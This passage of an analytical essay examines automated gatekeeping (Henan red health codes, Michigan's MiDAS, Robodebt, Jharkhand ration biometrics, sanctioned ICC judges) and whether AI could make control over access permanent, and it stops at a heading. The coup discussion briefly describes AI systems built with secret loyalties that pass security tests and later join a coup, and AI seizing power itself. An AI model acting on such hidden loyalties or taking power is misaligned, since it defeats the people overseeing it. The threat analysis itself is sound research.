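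But they trusted it as much as the others did, and they sent about as many messages. They may have stayed only because the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so this is weak evidence of when a real customer would leave. Demirer and colleagues found that many firms keep to a single model, which is not encouraging either. Firms pick models for reasons other than politics, but someone who already has a satisfactory answer also has little reason to spend time getting a second one.

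Comparing models can work even if not everyone does it. A few suspicious users found the February instruction in Grok, and the New York Times later documented the wider shift for everyone else. Researchers can also repeat the same questions for months, as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) did with material from Wikipedia. It found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%. Velez and colleagues think such audits could expose hidden persuasion, because the persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes.

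Comparing chatbots' answers is less useful for detecting bias when the models share a source of bias. Two American chatbots may both have learned from Chinese state media, or may both refuse to criticise the Thai king. In China, the government has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, and the remaining public chatbots must all satisfy the same regulator. A user there can ask five chatbots about Tiananmen Square and find that they agree, because the regulator would not have let any of them launch otherwise.

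## Automated control over payments, benefits and services

People can give up a chatbot they distrust much more easily than a bank card or, if they have lost their job, unemployment benefit. Computers help decide who can pay, travel or receive benefits by approving card payments, checking travellers' identity numbers and looking for fraud in claims. The organisation that controls access to money, food or transport may have nothing to do with the AI industry, but it uses automation to decide who gets them.

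An automated refusal usually has five steps:

1. The system identifies the person, for instance by a name, an identity number or a fingerprint.
2. It compares the person's record with a rule or a list, or calculates a score.
3. It denies the payment or service.
4. The organisation notifies the person and, ideally, explains why.
5. Someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews it.

The best-documented cases involved little or no AI:

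| Case | How the computer decided | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health codes in Henan, 2022 | A list that officials supplied | The list had nothing to do with health |
| China's court blacklist | A list of people who had not obeyed a judgment | It is only as fair as the courts |
| MiDAS in Michigan, 2013–2015 | Fixed rules | Bad rules, poor notice and late review |
| Robodebt in Australia, 2015–2019 | One piece of arithmetic | The arithmetic was wrong for irregular earners |
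| Food rations in Jharkhand, from 2016 | Fingerprint matching | Eligible people could not prove who they were |
| Judges under US sanctions, from 2025 | Names on a US government list | Refusals spread to companies the sanctions didn't bind |

Fingerprint matching comes closest to AI, but it only establishes a person's identity. None of these systems had to interpret what a person had said or done.

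### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022, several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors planned to gather in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June to demand their money. At the time, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to enter public places. A red code meant the holder might have COVID-19, had to quarantine and could not use public transport.

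China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports the official finding that two officials in the city's epidemic control centre decided to turn depositors' health codes red. Three other people, including a deputy manager of the city's data company, carried out the decision. They arranged for the codes of 1,317 bank customers to turn red when scanned in Henan. Of these customers, 446 had travelled to the province and scanned a venue's code there, while the other 871 were elsewhere. The Global Times describes one depositor whose code turned red after he scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou station's code posted in a chat group.

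The investigators called this a typical abuse of power. They said the officials' reasons were unrelated to the epidemic but did not say what they were. Zhang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, writes that the officials wanted to stop victims of the banking scandal from protesting. The senior official lost his posts, his deputy was demoted, and the other three received demerits.

The software probably worked as its designers intended, since it restricted everyone on the list, but it could not detect that the list was fraudulent. Five people could therefore confine more than a thousand others without sending police. The depositors noticed quickly because they were in touch with one another and their codes turned red on the same day, including those of some who had not left home. If officials had instead picked out a few organisers over several weeks, they might not have been caught.

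Punishing the five did not solve the problem either. Sixth Tone reported the following month that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones.

### China's court blacklists

China has no national "social credit score" that rates every citizen and determines what each may do, although foreign accounts often describe one. The term covers a loose collection of company records, lists kept by different agencies and local points schemes, most of which have little effect on daily life.

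Since 2013, China's Supreme People's Court has published a list naming people who, according to a court, could obey a judgment but have not, usually by failing to pay a debt. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Computers enforce much of this by checking at the time of booking whether a customer's identity number is on the list, without rating anyone's behaviour.

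The Financial Times counted about 8.5 million people on the list in late 2023. The court reported that new listings fell to about 2.46 million in 2024, the first annual fall in ten years. It also reported about 2.82 million removals, so the list probably shrank that year.

This is a fairly plain form of conditional access, since the debtor knows what the court demands and paying restores access. Barring debtors from luxury hotels also has a sensible connection to the debt, though the connection is weaker when a child loses a school place. The problem is that the list enforces whatever the courts decide. The journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case over something he had published, and in 2017 he discovered that he was blocked from buying a plane ticket, just as a businessman hiding his assets would be.

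### False debts in Michigan and Australia

Unlike the officials in Henan, who knew that the depositors weren't ill, Michigan's unemployment agency seems to have believed that it was catching cheats. The recession had left it owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. It hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

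*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how MiDAS worked. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS issued a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. If a claimant didn't answer in time, the system's rules produced a finding of deliberate fraud. They produced the same finding if the claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also said she had made an honest mistake. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, and none of the rules could determine whether someone had meant to deceive.

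The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, it took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Many people never saw the accusation. In another opinion in the case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that MiDAS sometimes failed to send the questionnaire or posted it to an online account the claimant no longer used. The system searched six years of old claims, so it often questioned people who had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to log in. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had claimed in 2013, learned from a credit report how much the agency was demanding: $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

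Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases in under two years, and that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. A fuller state review later that year found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

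Human involvement evidently helped, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The benefit was limited because staff had to apply the same logic trees. A consulting company, CSG, had advised the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the computer proposed, but this check would have favoured the computer because an examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's approval.

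The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, less than two years after they began, but correcting the damage took much longer. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to suspend collection. Bridge Michigan found that weeks later the state was still taking a quarter of Ford worker Jason Doss's pay, having already taken more than $14,000 from him. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that other people lost their homes or went bankrupt, and that some were still failing credit checks.

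The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement seven years after the victims had sued, and a court approved it in January 2024. It covered only people whose money or property the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. About 8,100 people were eligible, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

Australia made a similar mistake with many more people. Its Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the government claimed it had overpaid them.

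Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and honestly claims benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, his income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 in the months when he earned nothing. Officials had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. CSG had recommended similar averaging in Michigan when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures.

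The Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after conceding a test case in court, and began refunds in 2020. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. In September 2025, ten years after the pilot, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

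Neither government needed advanced technology to do this. Automation made accusations cheap to send, but the accused still had to spend days answering one or pay a lawyer. An agency that spends a dollar on each letter makes money if one recipient in a hundred pays a $500 debt, whether or not any of them owed it. Errors that nobody contests also look like successes in the agency's accounts.

### Fingerprints for food rations

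A gatekeeper can also exclude eligible people at the first step, by failing to recognise them. The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where households buy heavily subsidised grain from licensed shops. Dealers were selling some of the grain elsewhere, so the state began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, before a household could collect its ration.

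*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on the change. The researchers worked with the state to randomly choose which of 132 subdistricts, home to about 15 million beneficiaries, would get the checks first. The other subdistricts served as a comparison, so differences between the two groups were probably due to the checks.

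The fingerprint requirement by itself didn't reduce theft. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost about 10% of their benefits.

In 2017 the state began using the new transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If the records showed that a dealer should still have grain in stock, the state sent less. Theft fell sharply, but so did the rations people received. Many dealers had already sold the missing grain, so they had less to hand out when the state cut their supplies. Corruption fell over the whole period, but between 1.5 million and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

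The state was also cancelling the cards of supposed "ghost" beneficiaries. The same economists found in a survey that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire.

The study doesn't show that biometric checks are always harmful. A state that had helped people link their numbers first and had forgiven the dealers' old shortfalls might have reduced theft with much less harm to the hungry. A household that can't collect its grain loses a meal, whereas an AI user who fails an identity check can often try another provider. An error rate that is tolerable for AI access can therefore be unacceptable for food rations.

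### Judges without bank cards

Jharkhand's government excluded people from a programme it ran itself, but sanctions let a government exclude someone from services run by private companies, including companies in other countries. The United States has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court and its prosecutor, whose lost email account had alarmed European governments. The American government's stated reason is that the court has no authority over the United States or Israel, neither of which is a member. The court had issued the warrant for Israel's prime minister and opened a case on alleged war crimes by American troops in Afghanistan.

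The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, on 20 August 2025. Heise's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* reports that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts immediately. He can't use most credit cards, because Visa and Mastercard are American. *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026) reports that a hotel booking he made in France through Expedia was cancelled within hours. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and the Associated Press reports that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, stopped responding to her.

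None of this required AI. Companies compare customers' names with a government list, and their software rejects the matches. The sanctions bind Americans and American companies, but cautious European banks also drop listed customers, a practice that Verfassungsblog (2025) calls over-compliance.

Such a bank makes the same calculation as an AI provider that blocks requests that are probably harmless. If a customer brings in €200 a year and a breach of sanctions might cost €1 billion, the bank saves money by dropping him if it sees more than a 1 in 5 million chance of that penalty. A careful bank could drop the judge for this reason without any hostility to him.

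Guillou finds the sanctions most troublesome where Europe has no alternative. The banks also offer him no effective review, which is another condition that worries Marciniak. A foreign government put him on the sanctions list, and his bank can't remove him.

Three judges, including Prost, sued the US administration in June 2026. According to *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (Psaledakis, 2026), they argue that the sanctions exceed the president's emergency powers and are meant to punish them for past rulings and influence future ones. They say they can no longer use banking services or book travel, and in some cases can't get health insurance. This comes close to making access to a service depend on an unrelated demand, since a judge's rulings have nothing to do with her bank card. The administration could reply that sanctions have always worked by making life difficult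 for their targets, and that it chose these judges because of their rulings against Americans and an ally.

On 9 October 2026, the United States added the entire International Criminal Court to its sanctions list. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that American companies have six months to end their business with the court. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the European Union to activate its blocking statute before that deadline. The statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. A bank would then face a penalty for dropping a sanctioned judge as well as a risk in keeping him, which should make it less inclined to drop him.

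### What AI adds

These cases show that a gatekeeper can do a great deal of harm with lists and simple rules. AI could extend this control in several ways, some of which already exist.

AI makes monitoring cheaper. If a million people each wrote 10,000 words of messages a month, reading them all would take more than 4,000 full-time staff. A language model could do it for roughly $3,000 a month at mid-2025 prices for open models, about $0.23 per million tokens. The low cost has been demonstrated, and AI providers already screen the requests they receive. Continuous screening of a whole population's messages to decide who gets payments or benefits is still a forecast, and it would require access to those messages.

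AI can also judge evidence that doesn't fit in a table. The officials in Henan needed a list of bank customers, but a language model could search social media posts for people who seem likely to protest. Governments have started to use this ability. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent supporters of Hamas, whose visas it could then revoke. Nobody has shown that these judgments are accurate. A sarcastic post or a quotation could easily mislead a model, as it could a hurried official.

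The same ability could prevent some injustices. MiDAS ignored a claimant's explanation that she had made a mistake, while a language model could have read it and compared it with her payslips. But lawyers could examine MiDAS's logic trees line by line and show the court where they went wrong. A language model's decision may be harder to contest, because the fluent explanation that comes with it may not reflect how the model reached the decision.

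Automation also reduces the number of officials who could refuse an order. In Michigan this happened to a modest degree, because the agency no longer needed staff to agree before it accused someone of fraud. The Henan case still required five people, any of whom could have objected or told a journalist. AI that carried out such an order by itself would require fewer. A ruler might be able to replace most police officers, clerks and technicians this way, but this is a forecast, and it depends on AI systems obeying orders that people might have refused.

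AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or filling in forms, may become another gatekeeper between people and the services they need. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting Americans buy from some online shops inside ChatGPT. Companies have also begun to dispute which agents may use their websites. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser could shop on a customer's behalf, and accused it of disguising its agent as an ordinary visitor. Perplexity said that customers have a right to choose their own assistant.

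The idea that most people will depend on agents to rent a flat or apply for benefits is still a forecast. If they do, a shop or benefits office could refuse to deal with a person's agent, and the agent's provider could suspend the person's account, which would cut off their usual way of dealing with everyone else. They could still apply by hand as long as offices keep forms and phone lines for people without agents. An agent could also help with the steps that failed in Michigan, by noticing a questionnaire in a forgotten account, answering it within ten days and filing an appeal. People who have just lost their income are the most likely to need that help and may be the least able to pay for it.

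## Whether control over access could become permanent

Most of the exclusions described so far have ended or could still end. The US government let Anthropic bring back Fable 5 within three weeks, Michigan switched off its automatic fraud findings, and a later American president could lift the sanctions on the judges in The Hague. The victims sometimes lost a great deal, but a court, agency or electorate could still stop the harm. Some researchers fear that AI could support a kind of control that nobody could stop.

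Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set out what would have to happen. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Extreme AI-driven power concentration then has three parts:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. A company might pull far ahead of its rivals, for example, or a government might seize control of a developer's models.
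2. The actor uses this power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know.
3. The disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A company that owned every AI chip in the world and rented them to all customers on fair terms would have acquired power without disempowering anyone. The Henan officials disempowered more than a thousand people, but only temporarily, and that is far too few people to meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, which concerns most people in the world. Even a dictator who used AI to control one small country forever would fall outside it.

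Control over access is one route to this outcome. Different researchers have defended different parts of the argument, which needs five premises:

1. People come to depend on AI for essentials such as income, money and public services.
2. Gatekeepers can monitor and exclude people cheaply.
3. Gatekeepers need less human cooperation to enforce their will.
4. People who lose access have no adequate alternative.
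5. No institution can reverse the arrangement.

If all five are true, a small group that decides who gets access could keep most people in its power for good.

### Dependence on AI for essentials

Most people have some bargaining power today because others need their work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for more than a century. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this bargaining power if AI came to do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply than they do. Firms that insisted on human workers, or even on close human supervision, would lose to competitors that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would speed up the shift to AI.

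Control over access could develop without anyone planning it. If AI did most paid work, most people would no longer earn wages and would have to live on investments or payments from the state. Whoever made those payments could attach conditions to them. A baker who criticised the government would then risk losing her income as well as the AI service that does her bookkeeping.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will replace people in this way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that jobs will shift towards specifying tasks and supervising AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite research on truck drivers, who also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers, tasks that machines will take over much later than motorway driving. In slides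 also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". When the two returned to the subject in 2026, in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in the value of work, but Kulveit and colleagues didn't predict one. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that the effects may be gradual only at first. Slow change would mainly help by giving voters time to notice it and respond.

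Studies of today's chatbot users can't show whether control over access could become permanent either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, distinguishes a user's disempowerment in a particular situation from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult letter can still write the next one alone, but a person can't make employers want their skills again by giving up chatbots.

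### Monitoring and exclusion at low cost

The best evidence that AI helps a government control people comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. It found that police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest.

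A simple comparison couldn't show whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the best-equipped places might also have the most protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which officials can't control. They estimated how much unrest the local weather would normally produce on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether it produced less in places where the police already had more facial recognition. Leaving out the other terms, their model is

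unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × weather × AI

"Weather" measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, and "AI" measures how much facial recognition local security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, both in standard deviations. In the basic version, *a* is about 0.92 and *b* about −0.23, so the weather has an effect of about 0.92 in a place with an average amount of facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition cuts that effect by a quarter, to about 0.69. Where security agencies had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was half or more, though cameras alone made no difference.

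Beraja and colleagues also looked at AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. It had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run places having more technology and fewer protests. But the estimate is imprecise. With all the controls included, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The researchers also say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

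Facial recognition identified protesters, but it didn't cut them off from anything. The evidence that excluding people takes few resources comes from earlier cases, such as the red health codes, which used lists and simple rules. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different political regimes and finds that the features that enable authoritarian control aren't necessarily tied to advanced or accurate AI. These features, which also occur in democracies, include overreliance on automation, the merging of large databases and gaps in oversight.

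This makes cheap control more plausible, but it also raises an objection. If crude systems are enough, governments have had the means of control for years, yet many of the people subject to these systems could still sue, vote or protest. Cheap monitoring therefore can't make control permanent on its own, and AI would have to change something else as well.

### Less need for human cooperation

AI might reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Coups have usually failed when too few soldiers and officials cooperated. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders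 could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of the same protection. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. The same could happen to a government that taxed AI companies' profits and relied on AI for its security, even if it still held elections.

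A successful coup leaves a small group in charge, but gradual disempowerment could leave nobody in charge, because people might hand so many decisions to AI systems that the systems effectively held power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore give good reasons to think that ordinary people could lose their bargaining power, but weaker reasons to think that a particular gatekeeper would gain it.

The evidence so far is modest. In China, local police hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, but the officers could still refuse an order.

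A reader of *AI-enabled coups* raised a good objection in a comment. A leader who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily use people to supervise it while seizing power from them. The AI might then take power for itself. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it is also a danger to everyone else. Until machines could run power stations and chip factories, a ruler would also need people to run them, and those people could strike.

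Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to stay in control of AI because existing institutions check important decisions at several points. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, since much of it is classified and follows different dynamics, so their argument doesn't cover the soldiers and weapons that matter most in a coup.

### No alternative for the people excluded

Stead and Hobbs support this premise with figures on concentration. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

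These shares show how few suppliers there are, but the suppliers still compete. Power in the wider world is also much less concentrated than it is in the chip industry. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, but Hadshar also notes that almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, so many people would have little say if their government became the gatekeeper.

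Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can keep advanced AI scarce for long, because the techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also say AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons require and which is very hard to get. The last claim goes a little too far, because running a large model for millions of people requires chips that few companies can make. Still, someone banned by one provider can usually find another model today.

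The premise is more plausible for things people might come to access through AI. If a benefits office accepts claims only from approved agents, a second chatbot doesn't help a claimant. Stead and Hobbs point out that a society can become dependent on AI either because AI becomes essential or because the alternatives disappear. The office might close its counters and phone lines simply to save money, and a later government could then exploit their absence.

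### No institution able to reverse it

Control over access could be permanent only if the yearly chance of losing it were extremely low. A regime with a 2% chance of falling in any given year has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 10,000. If AI halved the chance that revolts succeed, many dictatorships would last longer, but none would become permanent.

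A regime would have to overcome nearly everything that has ended past regimes to become close to permanent. Stead and Hobbs suggest how AI might help. Senior officials could no longer threaten a leader who didn't need them. Workers and soldiers would lose the leverage they get from being able to withhold their labour, and foreign rivals might never catch up if the regime's lead in AI kept growing. Even the leader's death might change little if AI systems went on enforcing the leader's values.

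In the Chinese study, Beraja and colleagues found a process that reinforces itself. After a company won its first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including software for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on political control therefore funded better AI, which could in turn strengthen that control. But the researchers say this cycle isn't inevitable, because autocrats also discourage innovation, for instance by seizing successful companies.

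Control could also become entrenched without a coup. In an interview presented by Qureshi, Hadshar says that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and may not work against vast numbers of AI workers. A court that takes seven years to settle a case, as happened in Michigan, would be little use against an administration that could rewrite its systems every night. In the profile for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Hadshar also warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

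Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts leave out opposition. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful resistance. Jedlička counters that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, perhaps even before the technology arrives, because they expect it. The path could then branch or reverse.

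Kulveit and colleagues anticipated that companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and persuasion, making it harder for voters to respond. The evidence from China also suggests that AI can weaken the protests on which Jedlička's argument partly relies, although plenty of unrest remained. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle but doesn't show that the opposition would win.

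Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that concentration alone doesn't show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Someone who predicts either must also explain how the powerful would do harm and why every means of correction would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the serious risks of ordinary AI, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's whole future. They differ from more worried researchers on this point mainly over how long the damage would last.

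### Premises the conclusion cannot do without

The argument that control over access could become permanent holds only if people depend on that access, those excluded have no good alternative, and no institution can reverse the arrangement. If either of the first two conditions is missing, the gatekeeper has little to threaten people with. If an institution can reverse the arrangement, there may still be years of terrible abuse, but the control isn't permanent.

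The claim that no institution could reverse control over access relies heavily on rulers needing less human cooperation than they did in the past. Regimes that employed hundreds of thousands of police and informers have fallen when those people stopped obeying. If future gatekeepers still need such people, there is little reason to think their control would be more permanent than that of those regimes.

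The argument depends less on monitoring being cheap, since a gatekeeper can exclude a whole nationality or region without monitoring anyone in it. That premise also has the best evidence. There is almost no direct evidence about irreversibility, and it is hard to see how anyone could get it before it was too late to prevent permanent control.

A group with an army of machines that obeyed it could stage a coup even if nobody depended on AI for food or income, so giving AI users better alternatives would do little to prevent one.

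Five plausible premises can still lead to an improbable conclusion. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true only about a third of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against taking such figures seriously, because there are no comparable past events or precise models to base them on, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. But even a much smaller chance of permanent domination would be alarming.

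### Restricting dangerous AI or spreading it

Giving more people control of powerful AI, the obvious remedy for concentration, could be more dangerous than leaving it with a few companies. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts, such as design a new pathogen. A company that runs a dangerous model on its own computers can refuse that person access and withdraw the model if its filters fail. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Regulators can also inspect a few companies much more easily than thousands.

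This argument is strong, especially for biology, where a single failure could kill millions of people. Those deaths would be permanent, whereas most abuses of access can stop.

Restricting access to AI also creates the power to exclude people who pose no danger. A company that can refuse someone who wants to make a pathogen can also refuse a baker, and a government that licenses the company can tell it to. A few companies are easier for a government to regulate than many, but also easier to use for its own ends. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to grow. As models become cheaper to train, a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control more and more, perhaps including open-weight models, every new release and the movement of researchers between countries.

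They add that restriction leaves society with a single point of failure. If many services rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the model leaks, a society that relied on keeping it secret has no other defence.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather protect the likely targets of attacks than restrict access to AI. Governments could help hospitals and power companies find and repair flaws in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures work wherever the attack comes from, and they give nobody control over who may use AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that US governments have done too little of this, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Even a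 few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it well.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that spreading AI more widely would make a superintelligent system harder to contain if one were ever built, but they argue that central control would worsen the abuses they consider more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether people can hold the powerful to account and contest their decisions.

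Whether control over access could become permanent also depends on how much a restriction covers. A rule that only stops models from helping with dangerous pathogens gives its enforcers little power over a baker who uses AI to do her accounts. But if every user needs a licence to use any capable model, whoever issues the licences can threaten to cut off everything she uses AI for.

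## Open models, second suppliers and public computing

If an AI provider bans a baker over a political post, she can probably open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one model needs longer to switch. Neither has an easy alternative if a government tells every provider in the country to refuse them. So the value of an alternative depends on how much it lets people do after they lose access, how soon they can use it, and whether whoever cut them off can block it too.

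### Running a model without its developer

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that providers can't change or retire a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and that its owner can run it without sending them any data. The developer therefore can't read the owner's requests or secretly weaken the answers. But the copy keeps any slant the model learned in training, including the political omissions of some Chinese models.

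The best open models are too large for most people to run. The leading one, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone require 18 chips, which in practice means three servers with eight chips each. If each chip rented for $2.50 an hour, the servers would cost about $44,000 a month, which a hospital could afford but a baker couldn't.

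She could use a smaller model if she knows somebody who can set it up. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. That is probably good enough for bookkeeping.

Skill and upkeep are common obstacles for companies too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,400 developers on the difficulties of using open models. The most common was infrastructure costs (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough.

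Most people who use a large open model will therefore rent it from a company that runs it for them. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven companies were already offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A customer banned by one of them can try the other six, but each host can still set its own conditions for access. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using the Kimi models it hosts to build a competing AI system.

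### The gap to the best closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. It takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

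Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro on this index, so the original Fable 5 scores lower than Kimi. Less than five months after the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, anyone with enough chips could download and run a model with a higher general score.

Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so results on public tests may overstate how capable open models are.

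The gap also varies with the type of work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, which by the usual formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The lead is clear, but a firm that lost access to Fable 5 could still get a lot done with Kimi K3. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models like Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, whereas nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 in early 2025.

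A lag of three or even eight months hardly matters to the baker, because the bakery's accounts are no harder this year than last. It matters much more to a bank defending its network against attackers who have the newest model, or to a software company whose competitors have it. For these companies, a fallback that is excellent now may be inadequate within months. They also depend on developers continuing to publish new models, which nobody has promised to do. Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, according to the blog Interconnected.

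### What the licences forbid

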